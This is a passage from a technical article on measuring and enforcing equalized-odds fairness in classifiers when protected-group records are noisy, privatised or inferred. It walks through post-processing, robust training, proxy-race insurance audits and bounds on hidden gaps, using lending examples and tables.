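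The researchers split the data at random into three equal parts, one to train both models, one to choose the post-processing probabilities, and one to test. They applied the probabilities using people's true gender and averaged the results over 200 splits. Each of the 15 drugs has two gaps, one among users and one among non-users, and post-processing with guessed gender reduced 25 of the 30 gaps.

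That count flatters the method. For six of the drugs, including heroin, crack and ketamine, at most 22% of people are users, and the final error rate almost equals the share of users. This is the result one would expect from a rule that predicts "non-user" for nearly everyone, which satisfies equalized odds trivially. The other nine drugs are more informative:

| Drug | Gap among users, before | After | Gap among non-users, before | After |
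|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| Benzodiazepines | 0.074 | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| Cannabis | 0.092 | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| Cocaine | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.107 | 0.068 |
| Ecstasy | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.084 |
| Legal highs | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.047 |
| LSD | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.082 | 0.059 |
| Mushrooms | 0.084 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.075 |
| Nicotine | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.047 |

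Among users, the gap grew for ecstasy, legal highs, LSD and mushrooms, and the average over the nine drugs barely changed (0.084 before, 0.083 after). Among non-users, the gap grew only for cannabis, and the average fell from 0.093 to 0.069. With 40% of records wrong and groups of equal size, α + β is 0.8, so the theory guarantees only that the gap shrinks by at least a fifth.

Awasthi and colleagues attribute the increases to small samples, and the numbers support this explanation. Each part of the data has about 628 people, about 180 of whom have used LSD. If men and women were equally common among these users, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about 0.06 in a perfectly fair classifier. Post-processing with true gender left a gap of 0.061 among LSD users, and it also increased the gap among non-users of cannabis, to 0.077. But a violation of the independence condition could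 also have contributed. The sample check gave values between 0.03 and 0.043, and with 40% of records wrong, even 0.03 is compatible with a large hidden gap. The experiment is consistent with the theorem but is not a strong test of it.

The accuracy results were more consistent. For all 15 drugs, post-processing with guessed gender gave no more errors than post-processing with true gender. For cannabis, the error rate was 21.4% before post-processing, 22.7% with guessed gender and 25.5% with true gender.

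In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted correct records on purpose. They used 6,150 people from the COMPAS data on reoffending and 9,768 from Adult, a dataset about income. They used half of each dataset to choose the probabilities and the other half for testing. Each classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 and predicts the positive label above 0.5. The researchers switched the recorded group in four ways: at random, for everyone whose score was close to 0.5, and in each of these ways but only for people the classifier had misclassified. They again averaged over 200 splits.

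On COMPAS, much as in the simulations, the first two kinds of error left a gap that grew with the noise but stayed below the original gap at moderate noise levels. When errors in the recorded group were confined to misclassified people, which clearly violated the independence condition, the gap on Adult "explodes even for a moderate perturbation level". Such errors also cause the harm in the counterexample, where only wrongly rejected people had wrong records.

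A third experiment simulated repeatedly retraining a classifier when a group it serves badly makes up a smaller share of the data in the next round. Ordinary training can drive the minority group out almost entirely. Post-processing prevented this even when the recorded group was wrong for 45% of each group, or for 10% of one and 80% of the other. Distributionally robust optimisation, which uses no group data, also prevented it and was slightly more accurate. The experiment measured the minority's accuracy and share of the data, so it doesn't show how large the equalized odds gap was.

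### Noise at deployment

Awasthi and colleagues left noise at deployment to future work. For two groups, the algebra of their case extends to it, if the original classifier satisfies the independence condition and the records have the same error rates at deployment as in training. Let γ₀ and γ₁ be the chances that members of groups 0 and 1 have the wrong record, and q the share of people with Z = 1, all within one label. Each true group is now a mixture of people who face the rule for Z = 0 and people who face the rule for Z = 1. Averaging over them and subtracting the training equation as before gives

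remaining gap = ( d(1) × γ₀ (1 − γ₁) / q + d(0) × γ₁ (1 − γ₀) / (1 − q) ) × original gap.

In the running example, both fractions are 0.32, so the factor is 0.32 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.84 = 0.59 and the remaining gap is 0.118, as in the head count.

The two fractions sum to 1 − J × shrinkage factor, where J is the difference between the groups in the chance of being recorded as group 1. This sum is therefore an upper limit on the factor. When the lender applies the rule to A, the limit is one minus the shrinkage factor. In the running example, the limits are 0.64 and 0.4 respectively. Because J is at most 1, using the records at deployment weakens the guarantee when they are informative and point the right way.

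J and the shrinkage factor always have the same sign, and their product lies between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, noise at deployment never makes post-processing widen the gap, even if the recorded groups are negatively correlated with the true ones. With 80% of records wrong, a lender who used Z in both training and deployment would end up with rates of 0.70 and 0.58, the same as with 20% wrong, because the two sets of mislabelling cancel out. The gap of 0.29 arises when the lender switches to the true groups at deployment.

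None of this applies when the errors are related to the prediction. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, drop the independence condition and ask how large the true gap could be in the worst case. In their setting, each person's recorded group is a second model's guess, and the developer knows only how many people that model wrongly places in each group. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, with 10 members of each group recorded in the other, and post-processing has brought the true positive rate of both recorded groups to 0.64. In the worst case, all 20 misrecorded people would repay, and the lender approves the 10 who are really in group 1 but rejects the 10 who are really in group 0. The true positive rate is then 0.68 for the real group 1 and 0.60 for the real group 0. So here, with 2% of records wrong,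 a measured gap of zero guarantees only that the true gap is at most 0.08.

The method needs fairly accurate group records. Within each label, the number of people wrongly recorded in a group must not exceed either the number of approvals or the number of rejections in that recorded group. The running example doesn't meet this condition. Among creditworthy applicants, the lender wrongly records 100 as group 0 but rejects only 60 of all those recorded in that group.

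Bharti and colleagues also derive the classifier with the smallest worst-case gap. If equal numbers of people are wrongly assigned to each group, it is one with equal rates across the guessed groups, so naive post-processing is the right choice. Otherwise, the best classifier has unequal rates across them. In a simulation with 4% of guesses wrong, all in the same direction, naive post-processing gave a larger worst-case gap in false positive rates than no post-processing.

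Bharti and colleagues tested their method on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, using a model that predicts patients' sex from the image and is wrong 2.3% of the time. Before post-processing, they could guarantee that true positive rates differed between the sexes by at most about 0.10. After post-processing with their method, they could guarantee a difference of at most 0.06. Naive post-processing gave a weaker guarantee but a smaller actual gap. They reply, fairly, that a developer without the true attribute could not know this. Still, the stronger guarantee from their method may come with a larger actual gap.

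### Keeping the record out of the final decision

Post-processing requires knowing every new applicant's group, which most other fairness methods do not. According to *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025), this requirement greatly limits the method's use. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 classifiers on four datasets while varying the noise in recorded sex. Seven of the classifiers were conventional fairness methods, and only two of those, both post-processing methods, used the attribute at prediction time.

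Ghosh and colleagues found that one method with no access to group data achieved equalized odds for men and women under various conditions. But their measure averages the signed gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. A classifier whose true positive rate is 0.1 higher for men and whose false positive rate is 0.1 higher for women scores zero, the best possible score, although it violates both conditions of equalized odds.

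Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, allow for wrong records in the training data, the test data and all future cases. They can do so because their classifiers use only X, so a wrong record for a new case cannot affect the decision.

A lender whose existing model takes the group as an input can also remove it afterwards. *CAFP* (2026) proposes running the model twice for each applicant, once with each value of the group, and averaging the two outputs:

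new score = ½ × ( f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) ).

The averaged score depends only on X, so under randomised response the independence condition holds again, and a measured gap of zero implies a true gap of zero. The paper argues that averaging improves equalized odds. Averaging does not guarantee a gap of zero, however, because it removes only the direct effect of the group input, and a disparity that arises through income or postcode can remain.

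## Training a predictor that is fair on the true attribute

A predictor that ignores the recorded group Z can still have a large true gap, and ordinary post-processing on Z leaves part of that gap. Mozannar and colleagues combine the two approaches and correct for the noise. On half the data, they train a predictor Ŷ that uses only the features X, while limiting its measured gap. On the other half, they learn how to adjust its decisions using Z, requiring equal rates across the true groups. The procedure needs the exact noise probabilities, which randomised response supplies.

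### Training on the features alone

The training step looks for the most accurate predictor whose measured gap is below a small tolerance. It uses the reductions approach, an algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018. The algorithm gives each fairness constraint a penalty weight. In each round, it trains a classifier to minimise errors plus penalties, then raises the weights of the constraints that this classifier violates. The final predictor picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

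Since Ŷ doesn't use Z, exactly equal measured rates would imply equal true rates. With a tolerance above zero, Lemma 2 of the paper gives only an upper limit on the true gap:

(5C / s²) × ( 2/B + 6R + 10 √( 2 ln(64k/δ) / (n s) ) ).

The letters n, k, s, δ and C mean the same as in the earlier sample-size bound, and C grows as privacy gets stronger. B is the largest total penalty weight the algorithm allows. R is the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures how well its models can fit random labels.

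C appears because the algorithm controls the measured gap, which is smaller than the true one. When ε is close to zero, almost any classifier meets the constraint. R appears because the algorithm chooses a model using the same records it uses to measure the gap, and a rich class contains many models that look fair on those records by chance. Since C multiplies R, a rich class weakens the guarantee more when privacy is strong.

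The corresponding bound on the error rate has no privacy term. The best predictor that satisfies equalized odds on the true attribute A also satisfies it on the noisy attribute Z, so it remains a candidate despite the noise.

### Correcting the decisions

The correction step chooses only 2k numbers for k groups, so the richness of the model class no longer affects the fairness guarantee. Each number, u(ŷ, z), is the probability of final approval for someone with initial prediction ŷ and recorded group z. The final decision is denoted Ỹ.

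Members of a true group a have different records, so their chance of final approval is an average:

ū(ŷ, a) = Σ_z Pr(Z = z | A = a) × u(ŷ, z).

Under randomised response, this is π times the probability for the group's own record plus π̄ times the probabilities for all the others. The average is valid because Ŷ uses only X and therefore carries no information about the noise. The final rate for group a and label y splits by the initial prediction:

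Pr(Ỹ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = ū(1, a) × r(a) + ū(0, a) × (1 − r(a)).

Here r(a) is the initial predictor's true rate for that label, which the lender estimates by inverting the measured rates. The right-hand side is linear in the unknown probabilities u, so a linear program can find them. It minimises

Σ [ Pr(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a, Y = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a, Y = 1) ] × ū(ŷ, a)

over all ŷ and a, subject to two constraints. Each u must lie between 0 and 1, and for both labels each group's final rate must be within a small tolerance of group 0's. The sum is the share of wrong decisions minus a constant.

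The paper's printed program uses probabilities over Z in this sum, although the appendix explains how to recover them over A. Combining probabilities over Z with ū would count the noise twice. A developer could instead use Z throughout the sum, with u in place of ū, because the total number of wrong decisions doesn't depend on how we group people.

### The corrected rule in the running example

The lender's classifier approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group 0, 60% in group 1, and nobody who would default. If the lender reversed any rejections, it would have to reverse the same share in both recorded groups to keep the false positive rates equal. That would add more errors than it removed, so the program reverses none. It keeps every approval where Z = 1 and 61.5% where Z = 0.

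Of the 200 approved creditworthy members of group 0, 160 are recorded as Z = 0, and about 98.5 of them keep their approval. The other 40 all keep theirs, for a total of 138.5. Of the 150 approved creditworthy members of group 1, 30 are recorded as Z = 0, and about 18.5 of them keep their approval. The other 120 all keep theirs, so the total is again 138.5. Both groups have a true positive rate of 138.5 / 250, or 0.554.

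The measured rates are 0.47 for Z = 0 and 0.64 for Z = 1, so an auditor who looks only at Z would call this fair predictor unfair. Inverting the posterior matrix would widen the gap, giving 0.41 and 0.70, because the final decision uses Z, which violates the independence condition. To audit the predictor properly, the auditor must apply the decomposition above, which requires the initial predictions and the probabilities u.

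The rates are equal only on average within each group. Creditworthy members of group 0 have a 49% chance of approval if their group is recorded correctly and 80% if it is recorded wrongly. Everyone does better with the record Z = 1, so applicants who understood the rule would have a reason to misstate their group before the randomisation. If they did, the assumed noise probabilities would be wrong.

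Noisier records make the correction more expensive:

| Records wrong | Approvals kept where Z = 0 | True positive rate, both true groups | Gap between recorded groups | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0.60 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.08 | 20.9% |
| 20% | 62% | 0.55 | 0.17 | 22.3% |
| 30% | 47% | 0.51 | 0.31 | 24.7% |
| 40% | 17% | 0.40 | 0.56 | 30.0% |

The lender wants to withdraw approvals from group 0 but can target only people recorded as Z = 0. As the records become less accurate, more of those people belong to group 1, so the lender must withdraw more approvals to close the same gap. With 45% of records wrong, the program rejects everyone the classifier approved where Z = 0. It also approves a random 15% of those the classifier rejected, and 38% of decisions are wrong. If the records were coin flips, the only fair rules would give people the same average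 chance of approval whatever the classifier predicted. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives a similar theoretical example, in which the only fair rules under noise targeted at one group are those that ignore the data.

Closing a smaller initial gap adds fewer wrong decisions, which is why the training step limits the measured gap even though it can't guarantee a small true gap. If training had brought the true positive rates to 0.72 and 0.68, the lender could keep 91% of approvals where Z = 0, and wrong decisions would rise only from 15% to 16.6%.

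### The guarantees

Theorem 1 in the paper covers the whole procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a large enough sample, the true gap of the final predictor is at most

√( ln(64/δ) / (2n) ) × 8kC² / s².

R does not appear in this limit, so a lender can use a complicated model without weakening it. The limit on the error rate now contains both C and R, because a larger gap after training takes more correction. Privacy weakened only the fairness guarantee in the training step, but in the full procedure it also weakens the guarantee on the error rate.

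These formulas describe how the guarantees scale, but they are far too loose for planning. In the running example, keeping the limit on the true gap below 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 300 million applicants.

The proof of the error limit also has a flaw. It relies on an earlier lemma that the best fair adjustment raises the error rate by at most the size of the initial gap. That lemma assumes the adjustment can use the true groups. In the running example, it would limit the error rate to 15% + 20% = 35%, but when 45% of records are wrong, the best fair adjustment has an error rate of 38%. The fairness guarantee does not depend on this step.

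Mozannar and colleagues adapt the training step to data in which some people report their true group and the rest do not. The algorithm learns to predict the label from everyone's data but checks the fairness constraint only on people who reported. If those who report are a random subset, the error guarantee improves with the total number of people, while the fairness guarantee improves only with the number of reports. The correction step cannot be used if nobody's group is known at decision time.

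### The test on income data

The researchers tested the procedure on the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the protected attribute is gender. They trained logistic regression models on 75% of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They compared the full procedure with the training step alone at several privacy levels.

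The full procedure had a smaller true gap than the training step alone at every privacy level, but it was less accurate. Its accuracy improved as privacy became weaker, consistent with the running example. The training step alone lost accuracy only under weak privacy, because its constraint had no effect under strong privacy.

Some of the difference in accuracy comes from the design of the comparison. When run alone, the training step used all of the roughly 36,600 training records, whereas the full procedure trained its initial predictor on half of them and kept the other half for the correction. The experiment also used only two groups and artificial noise with known probabilities, so it did not test what happens when a developer has to estimate those probabilities.

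### Replacing randomised response

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh keep the two-step procedure but change how noise is added to people's recorded groups. Their optimised mechanism for two groups records members of the larger group correctly with probability 1/2, however weak the privacy, and members of the smaller group correctly with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2. At ε = 1 these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.82, compared with 0.73 for everyone under randomised response.

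The mechanism minimises data unfairness, the paper's term for the difference between the recorded groups in the share of people with Y = 1. Because the noise depends only on A, this difference equals the true one multiplied by a shrinkage factor, computed here over everyone instead of within a label. Minimising it therefore means choosing the noise that hides group differences most. When the smaller group makes up 10% of people and ε = 1, the factor is 0.19 under randomised response and 0.11 under the optimised mechanism. A model trained on such records may learn less about the group, but an auditor will find it harder to measure a gap.

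The experiments compared the two mechanisms within the two-step procedure, using gender as the protected attribute and averaging results over 20 random splits. The datasets were Adult and LSAC, which contains law school records and whether each student passed the bar exam.

| Dataset | Privacy | Accuracy with the optimised mechanism | Equalized odds gap with the optimised mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
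| LSAC | Most levels of ε | Similar | Smaller |
| Adult | Larger ε | Similar | Smaller |
| Adult | Smaller ε | Higher | Larger |

On Adult under strong privacy, the new mechanism improves accuracy but reduces fairness. With unlimited data and the same initial predictor, it can't improve the correction step. Anyone holding randomised response records can turn them into optimised ones by changing some reports of the larger group (32% at ε = 1) into reports of the smaller group, so any adjustment that works with the optimised records is also possible with the randomised response records. The improvements must come from the training step or from smaller sampling errors, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

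Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also prove that less data unfairness leads to a fairer classifier, but only for demographic parity and under restrictive conditions on the classifiers. Large gaps can remain without the correction step. On the COMPAS data, a model trained on the optimised records at ε = 1 had an average gap of 0.20 across true and false positive rates.

### Tightening the tolerance

A lender that can't use Z at decision time needs a method that stops after training. Lamy and colleagues proposed a simple one, which the training step of the two-step procedure extends to more than two groups. Since the measured gap is the true gap times the shrinkage factor, a developer who wants a true gap of at most τ should require a measured gap of at most

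τ × (1 − α − β).

The developer estimates α and β, uses them to lower the tolerance, and runs any standard algorithm that accepts a tolerance. In the running example, keeping the true gap to at most 0.05 requires a tolerance of 0.03 on the records, or 0.014 if group 1 makes up only 10% of those who would repay. Equalized odds needs a separate tolerance for false positive rates, because α and β can differ between labels.

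The method needs two groups, a predictor that ignores Z, and people whose group was misrecorded to be typical of their true group. It also needs α and β, which Lamy and colleagues suggest estimating with methods designed for data with wrong labels. Those methods generally work only if some people's features leave almost no doubt about their group.

The paper tested the method on COMPAS data after switching the recorded race of 15% of people at random. The method kept unfairness on true race close to the requested tolerance with a small loss of accuracy, while training that ignored the noise exceeded the tolerance. Another baseline, which first tried to correct individual records, lost more accuracy. These main experiments used demographic parity as the fairness measure, with results averaged over three splits, and the paper reports similar patterns for equal opportunity.

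Sampling error limits how far a developer can tighten the tolerance. With the lender's 1,000 applicants, the measured gap has a typical sampling error of about 0.04, which is too large to check reliably whether the gap is within a tolerance of 0.014. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) bounds how much less fair a classifier can be on new people than on its training data. Under the independence condition, a developer with two groups could use a bound of this kind for the measured gap, then divide that bound by the shrinkage factor to bound the gap on the true attribute.

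### Allowing for every possible set of true groups

All the methods so far fail if the errors in the records are related to the prediction. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) drop the independence condition. They require the predictor to be fair for every set of true groups that is consistent with what the developer knows about the errors. The predictor may even use Z as an input.

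One of their two methods needs only an upper limit on the share of each group that has the wrong record. If a group is the same size in the records as in reality, its true rate differs from its measured rate by at most this share. In the running example, equal measured rates would guarantee only that each true rate is within 0.2 of the common value, so the true gap could be as large as 0.4. Under the independence condition, the gap would be zero. The training algorithm searches this range for the worst case and requires the predictor to be fair even there.

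Their other method uses more information and is less conservative. The developer gets the proportions of true groups within each recorded group from a small dataset that contains both, then considers every way of assigning people to true groups, based on their prediction, label and recorded group, that matches these proportions. Wang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to a nearly optimal predictor, but that version is often too slow to run, and the practical version has no such proof.

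| Method | Groups | May the final decision use Z? | What the developer must know | Can errors be related to the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step procedure | Two or more | Yes, in the correction step | Exact noise probabilities | No |
| Tightened tolerance | Two | No | α and β for each label | No |
| Robust, using error limits | Two or more | Yes | A limit on each group's error rate | Yes |
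| Robust, using group proportions | Two or more | Yes | The make-up of each recorded group | Yes |

Robust methods also reject some predictors that are fair on the true attribute. The two classifiers described earlier have identical counts in the lender's files, so a method that rejects the unfair one must also reject the fair one.

Wang and colleagues tested equalized odds on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, with three groups based on education. They moved between 10% and 50% of people to a random wrong group and averaged the results over ten splits. On average, both robust methods met the fairness constraints on the true groups at every noise level. Predictors trained on the noisy groups alone violated the constraints more as the noise grew. The robust methods made more prediction errors, especially the one that uses only error limits.

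The experiment doesn't test the methods' main advantage, because the researchers placed the errors at random. It also doesn't include tightening the tolerance or correcting for known noise, either of which might have worked as well with fewer drawbacks. The largest violation without any fairness constraint was also only 0.026, and a model trained on the true groups removed it with almost no loss of accuracy.

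### Standard methods as the errors grow

Many developers will run a standard fairness method on guessed groups. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested six such methods while varying the accuracy of the guesses. It measures fairness by disparate impact, the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable predictions, so the results concern demographic parity, not equalized odds.

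On COMPAS and credit card data, the researchers simulated guesses of the group that were between 0% and 100% accurate. The four methods that use the guessed group only in training became less fair as accuracy fell, even below 50%. The two that also use it at prediction time became fairer again as accuracy fell from 50% towards zero. This fits the earlier algebra for post-processing with noisy records at deployment.

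The third dataset contained posts by 736 politicians, and the researchers used existing models to guess gender from the posts. Without a fairness method, the ratio was 0.52, where 1 means equal rates. Post-processing with true gender raised it to 0.94. The best result from any method with guessed gender was 0.73, achieved by the reductions approach, which Mozannar and colleagues use in their training step.

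With guesses at about 75% accuracy, all six methods improved on the unadjusted model in all three datasets. Replacing true groups with guessed ones worsened results most for post-processing and for resampling, which changes how often each group appears in the training data. The study recommends using guessed groups only if they are at least 75% accurate, but that threshold is a poor guide to equalized odds. If a group makes up 10% of the people with a given label and a random 25% of records list the wrong group, the measured gap is only 21% of the true one.

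## Attributes inferred from other features

When a model guesses people's groups from their other features, the independence condition is doubtful. If the guess and the decision both depend on a person's postcode, the two will usually be related even among people with the same true group and label. Leaving the guess out of the classifier's inputs doesn't remove this link, because the postcode is still one of them.

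### A gap hidden by a shared feature

Under randomised response, the features carry no information about the errors once the true group is known. When a fixed rule g guesses the group from the features, so that Z = g(X), the features instead determine the errors completely. Independence can then hold for every classifier computed from X only if everyone with the same true group and label gets the same guess. With two groups, an informative guess meets this requirement only if it is always right or always wrong.

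A particular classifier may still satisfy the condition if its features are unrelated, within each group, to the features used to guess the group attribute. That is hard to arrange in lending, where guesses usually rely on addresses, which are related to income, house prices and credit history.

Suppose that 500 applicants would repay, half of them in each group. A lender guesses that everyone in the south of a city is in group 1 and everyone in the north is in group 0, which is correct for 80% of each group. The classifier also uses neighbourhood, and within each group its approval rate is 30 percentage points lower for southerners than for northerners. It uses length of credit history as well, which makes its approval rate 50 points higher for group 1 than for group 0 within each neighbourhood.

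| True group | Neighbourhood | Guess | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | South | Z = 1 | 200 | 120 | 0.6 |
| A = 1 | North | Z = 0 | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| A = 0 | South | Z = 1 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| A = 0 | North | Z = 0 | 200 | 80 | 0.4 |

The lender approves 125 of the 250 people in each guessed group, so both measured rates are 0.5. The true rates are 0.66 for group 1 (165 of 250) and 0.34 for group 0 (85 of 250).

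The measured gap is zero because two effects cancel. Living in the south lowers the rate for people guessed to be in group 1 by 0.3. The 0.5 advantage of true group 1 raises it by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because the share of people who really belong to group 1 is 60 points higher in the south than in the north. Inverting the posterior matrix and weighting people by their group probabilities both leave the two rates at 0.5, so neither correction for noise helps.

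The classifier in this example does not use Z as an input. As with the online form, removing the neighbourhood too might not help, because income or another related feature could reproduce the 30-point difference.

### The largest gap that guesses can hide

Suppose an auditor knows that the guess is 80% accurate for each group within the label, but has no reason to assume independence. How large could the true gap be when the measured gap is zero? Write t(a, z) for the approval rate of people with true group a and guess z, and take every gap as the rate for group 1 minus the rate for group 0. With equal groups, the true gap is

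0.8 × t(1,1) + 0.2 × t(1,0) − 0.2 × t(0,1) − 0.8 × t(0,0).

Equal measured rates require

0.8 × t(1,1) + 0.2 × t(0,1) = 0.8 × t(0,0) + 0.2 × t(1,0),

and each t must lie between 0 and 1. Maximising the gap under these constraints is a linear program, small enough to solve by hand. The equality says that 0.8 × (t(1,1) − t(0,0)) equals 0.2 × (t(1,0) − t(0,1)). Substituting this into the gap gives

true gap = 0.4 × (t(1,0) − t(0,1)).

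The difference in parentheses can't exceed 1, so the true gap is at most 0.4. It reaches 0.4 when, among people whose group was guessed wrong, the lender approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0. For example, with t(1,1) = 0.625 and t(0,0) = 0.375, both measured rates are 0.5, but the true rates are 0.7 and 0.3. The error limits used in robust training also allow a gap of 0.4 here, and they are not overcautious because a gap that large can occur.

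The largest possible true gap is smaller when a classifier approves very few people. If both measured rates equal m and m is below 0.2, then t(1,0) can be at most m / 0.2, and the limit on the true gap falls to 2m. For example, if both guessed groups have a false positive rate of 0.02, the true gap is at most 0.04. Similarly, for rates close to 1, the limit is 2 × (1 − m).

When the measured gap is not zero, the same algebra gives

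true gap = measured gap + 0.4 × (t(1,0) − t(0,1)).

In the running example, the measured rates were 0.64 for group 1 and 0.76 for group 0, a gap of −0.12. Under independence, the true gap is exactly −0.2. Without independence, it could be anything from −0.52 to 0.28, so the lender can't tell which group is worse off.

### Using the best guess in place of the group

A more accurate guess leaves less room for error, but even the best possible guess gives no guarantee. In May 2026, Generali Lince and colleagues proved a two-part proposition about guessing each person's most probable group from their features. The earlier example with scores shifted by 0.3 or −0.2 proves one part, that a prediction independent of this guess need not be independent of the true group.

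The other part concerns a developer who builds a fair predictor using true groups and then applies it to guessed groups. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a feature X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group 1 and between 0.5 and 1 in group 0. The fair predictor is 0.75X + 0.25 for group 1 and 1.5X − 0.5 for group 0, which spreads both groups' scores evenly between 0.25 and 1. The best guess is group 1 when X is at most 0.5 and group 0 otherwise, so the half of group 1 with X above 0.5 gets group 0's formula. As a result, 25% of group 1 scores above 0.625, compared with 50% of group 0.

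The proposition concerns demographic parity, but if everyone has the same label, both examples also violate the general form of equalized odds.

Generali Lince and colleagues' method uses each person's probability of belonging to each group, divided by the size of that group, instead of a hard guess at the person's group. It adjusts the scores to have the same distribution in each true group. On data about crime in 1,994 US communities, the method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than substituting guessed groups for true ones. It still needs good estimates of the group probabilities, and so some data on true groups.

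### Guessed race and insurance prices in North Carolina

US regulators have relied on guesses of borrowers' race in several cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013, and Colorado's draft rules for insurers propose similar tests. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examined what such tests measure. They combined North Carolina's public voter file, which lists names and self-reported race, with car insurance premiums from a price comparison website. The data cover 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes.

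The premiums are averages for a standard driver with a clean record, and they vary only with ZIP code, age and gender. The researchers guessed race using a version of BISG that adds first names, and assigned each voter to the most probable of five groups. The guessed race and the premium therefore both depend on ZIP code.

The guesses are right for 81% of voters. Of the voters guessed to be White, 86% are White, and of those guessed to be Black, 74% are Black. The paper reports these figures as the accuracy for White and Black voters, but the guesses correctly identify 91% of White voters and only 65% of Black voters, and they label 32% of Black voters as White. The paper also calls the errors between these two groups comparatively balanced, although the guesses label 140,072 Black voters as White and 82,036 White voters as Black.

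Xin and colleagues ran three regressions of monthly premiums on race, with White voters as the baseline. The first used reported race. The second used guessed race, with each premium replaced by the average for the voter's reported race. Premiums were then identical within each reported race, so errors in the guesses couldn't be related to premiums within a group, and any change from the first regression came only from mixing the groups. The third used guessed race and the original premiums.

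| Group | Extra premium, reported race | Mixing only | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

White voters pay the lowest premiums and are the largest group, so those whose race is guessed wrong pull down the averages of the other guessed groups. This mixing alone shrinks every disparity, by 36% for Black voters. But the full regression on guessed race overstates the Black disparity by 29%, so the errors must be related to premiums within the true groups, strongly enough to outweigh the shrinkage. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the regression still understates the disparity.

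ZIP codes appear to explain much of this. For every 100 White residents a ZIP code has beyond the statewide share, the method's overcount of White residents rises by about 18. For Black residents, the figure is 22. (The paper defines the miscount as true minus guessed numbers, but its results match its totals only if the miscount is guessed minus true.) The miscounts left after adjusting for racial make-up were also correlated with the part of premiums that reported race does not explain. The correlation remained after also adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment, although the evidence comes from only 100 ZIP codes.

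Controlling for age, gender and the three local measures in the regression didn't solve the problem. The Black disparity was $1.74 using reported race and $2.27 using guessed race. The Asian disparity was $1.18 with both.

The study compares average prices and has no true label or error rates, so it doesn't measure equalized odds. It does show, on a large real dataset, that errors in guessed race can be related to a decision within true groups, and that the resulting bias can be larger than the shrinkage and have the opposite sign.

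### Ranges from two separate datasets

Without independence, an auditor can still work out which gaps between groups are possible. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor who has two datasets but can't match individuals across them. One contains a lender's decisions, labels and features such as surname and ZIP code. The other, perhaps a census table, contains the same features and each person's group. For each surname and ZIP code, the auditor knows how many people belong to each group and how many the lender approved, but not how many of the approved people belong to each group.

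Kallus and colleagues prove that such data generally do not determine the gap, and they call any single estimate of it "fundamentally spurious". They instead compute a sharp range, which contains every gap consistent with both datasets and no others. The linear program above is a small case of this computation, with the two-valued guess as the only feature and a single label.

The width of the range depends heavily on the decisions. In the earlier example, the rich neighbourhood has 70 residents in group 0 and 30 in group 1, the poor one has 30 and 70, and all 200 people would repay. If the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, the data determine each group's true positive rate exactly.

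Now suppose the lender approves 73 people in the rich neighbourhood and 27 in the poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group 0 and 30 from group 1, so between 3 and 30 of the 73 could belong to group 1. In the poor neighbourhood, between 0 and 27 of the approved people could belong to group 1. Group 1 therefore has between 3 and 57 approvals among its 100 members, and group 0 has the rest, so the gap can be anything from −0.94 to 0.14.

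The ranges are wider for equalized odds than for demographic parity, because the auditor also doesn't know how many members of each group would repay. Suppose a neighbourhood has 70 members of group 0 and 30 of group 1, and 50 of these people would repay. The lender approves 25 of those 50 and nobody else. All 25 approved people could belong to group 1, and all 25 rejected people who would repay could belong to group 0. The true positive rates would then be 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0, and the reverse is just as possible. The difference in true positive rates, group 1 minus group 0, therefore ranges from −1 to 1, the widest range possible, while the difference in approval rates ranges from −0.36 to 0.83.

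More informative features narrow the range because they sort people into sets in which nearly everyone belongs to the same group or gets the same decision. Kallus and colleagues demonstrate this in case studies of mortgage lending and dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner. They also show how to narrow ranges by assuming smooth relationships between the variables. Bharti and colleagues point out that an auditor can't verify such an assumption without data that link groups to decisions and labels.

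### Bounds from the number of wrong guesses

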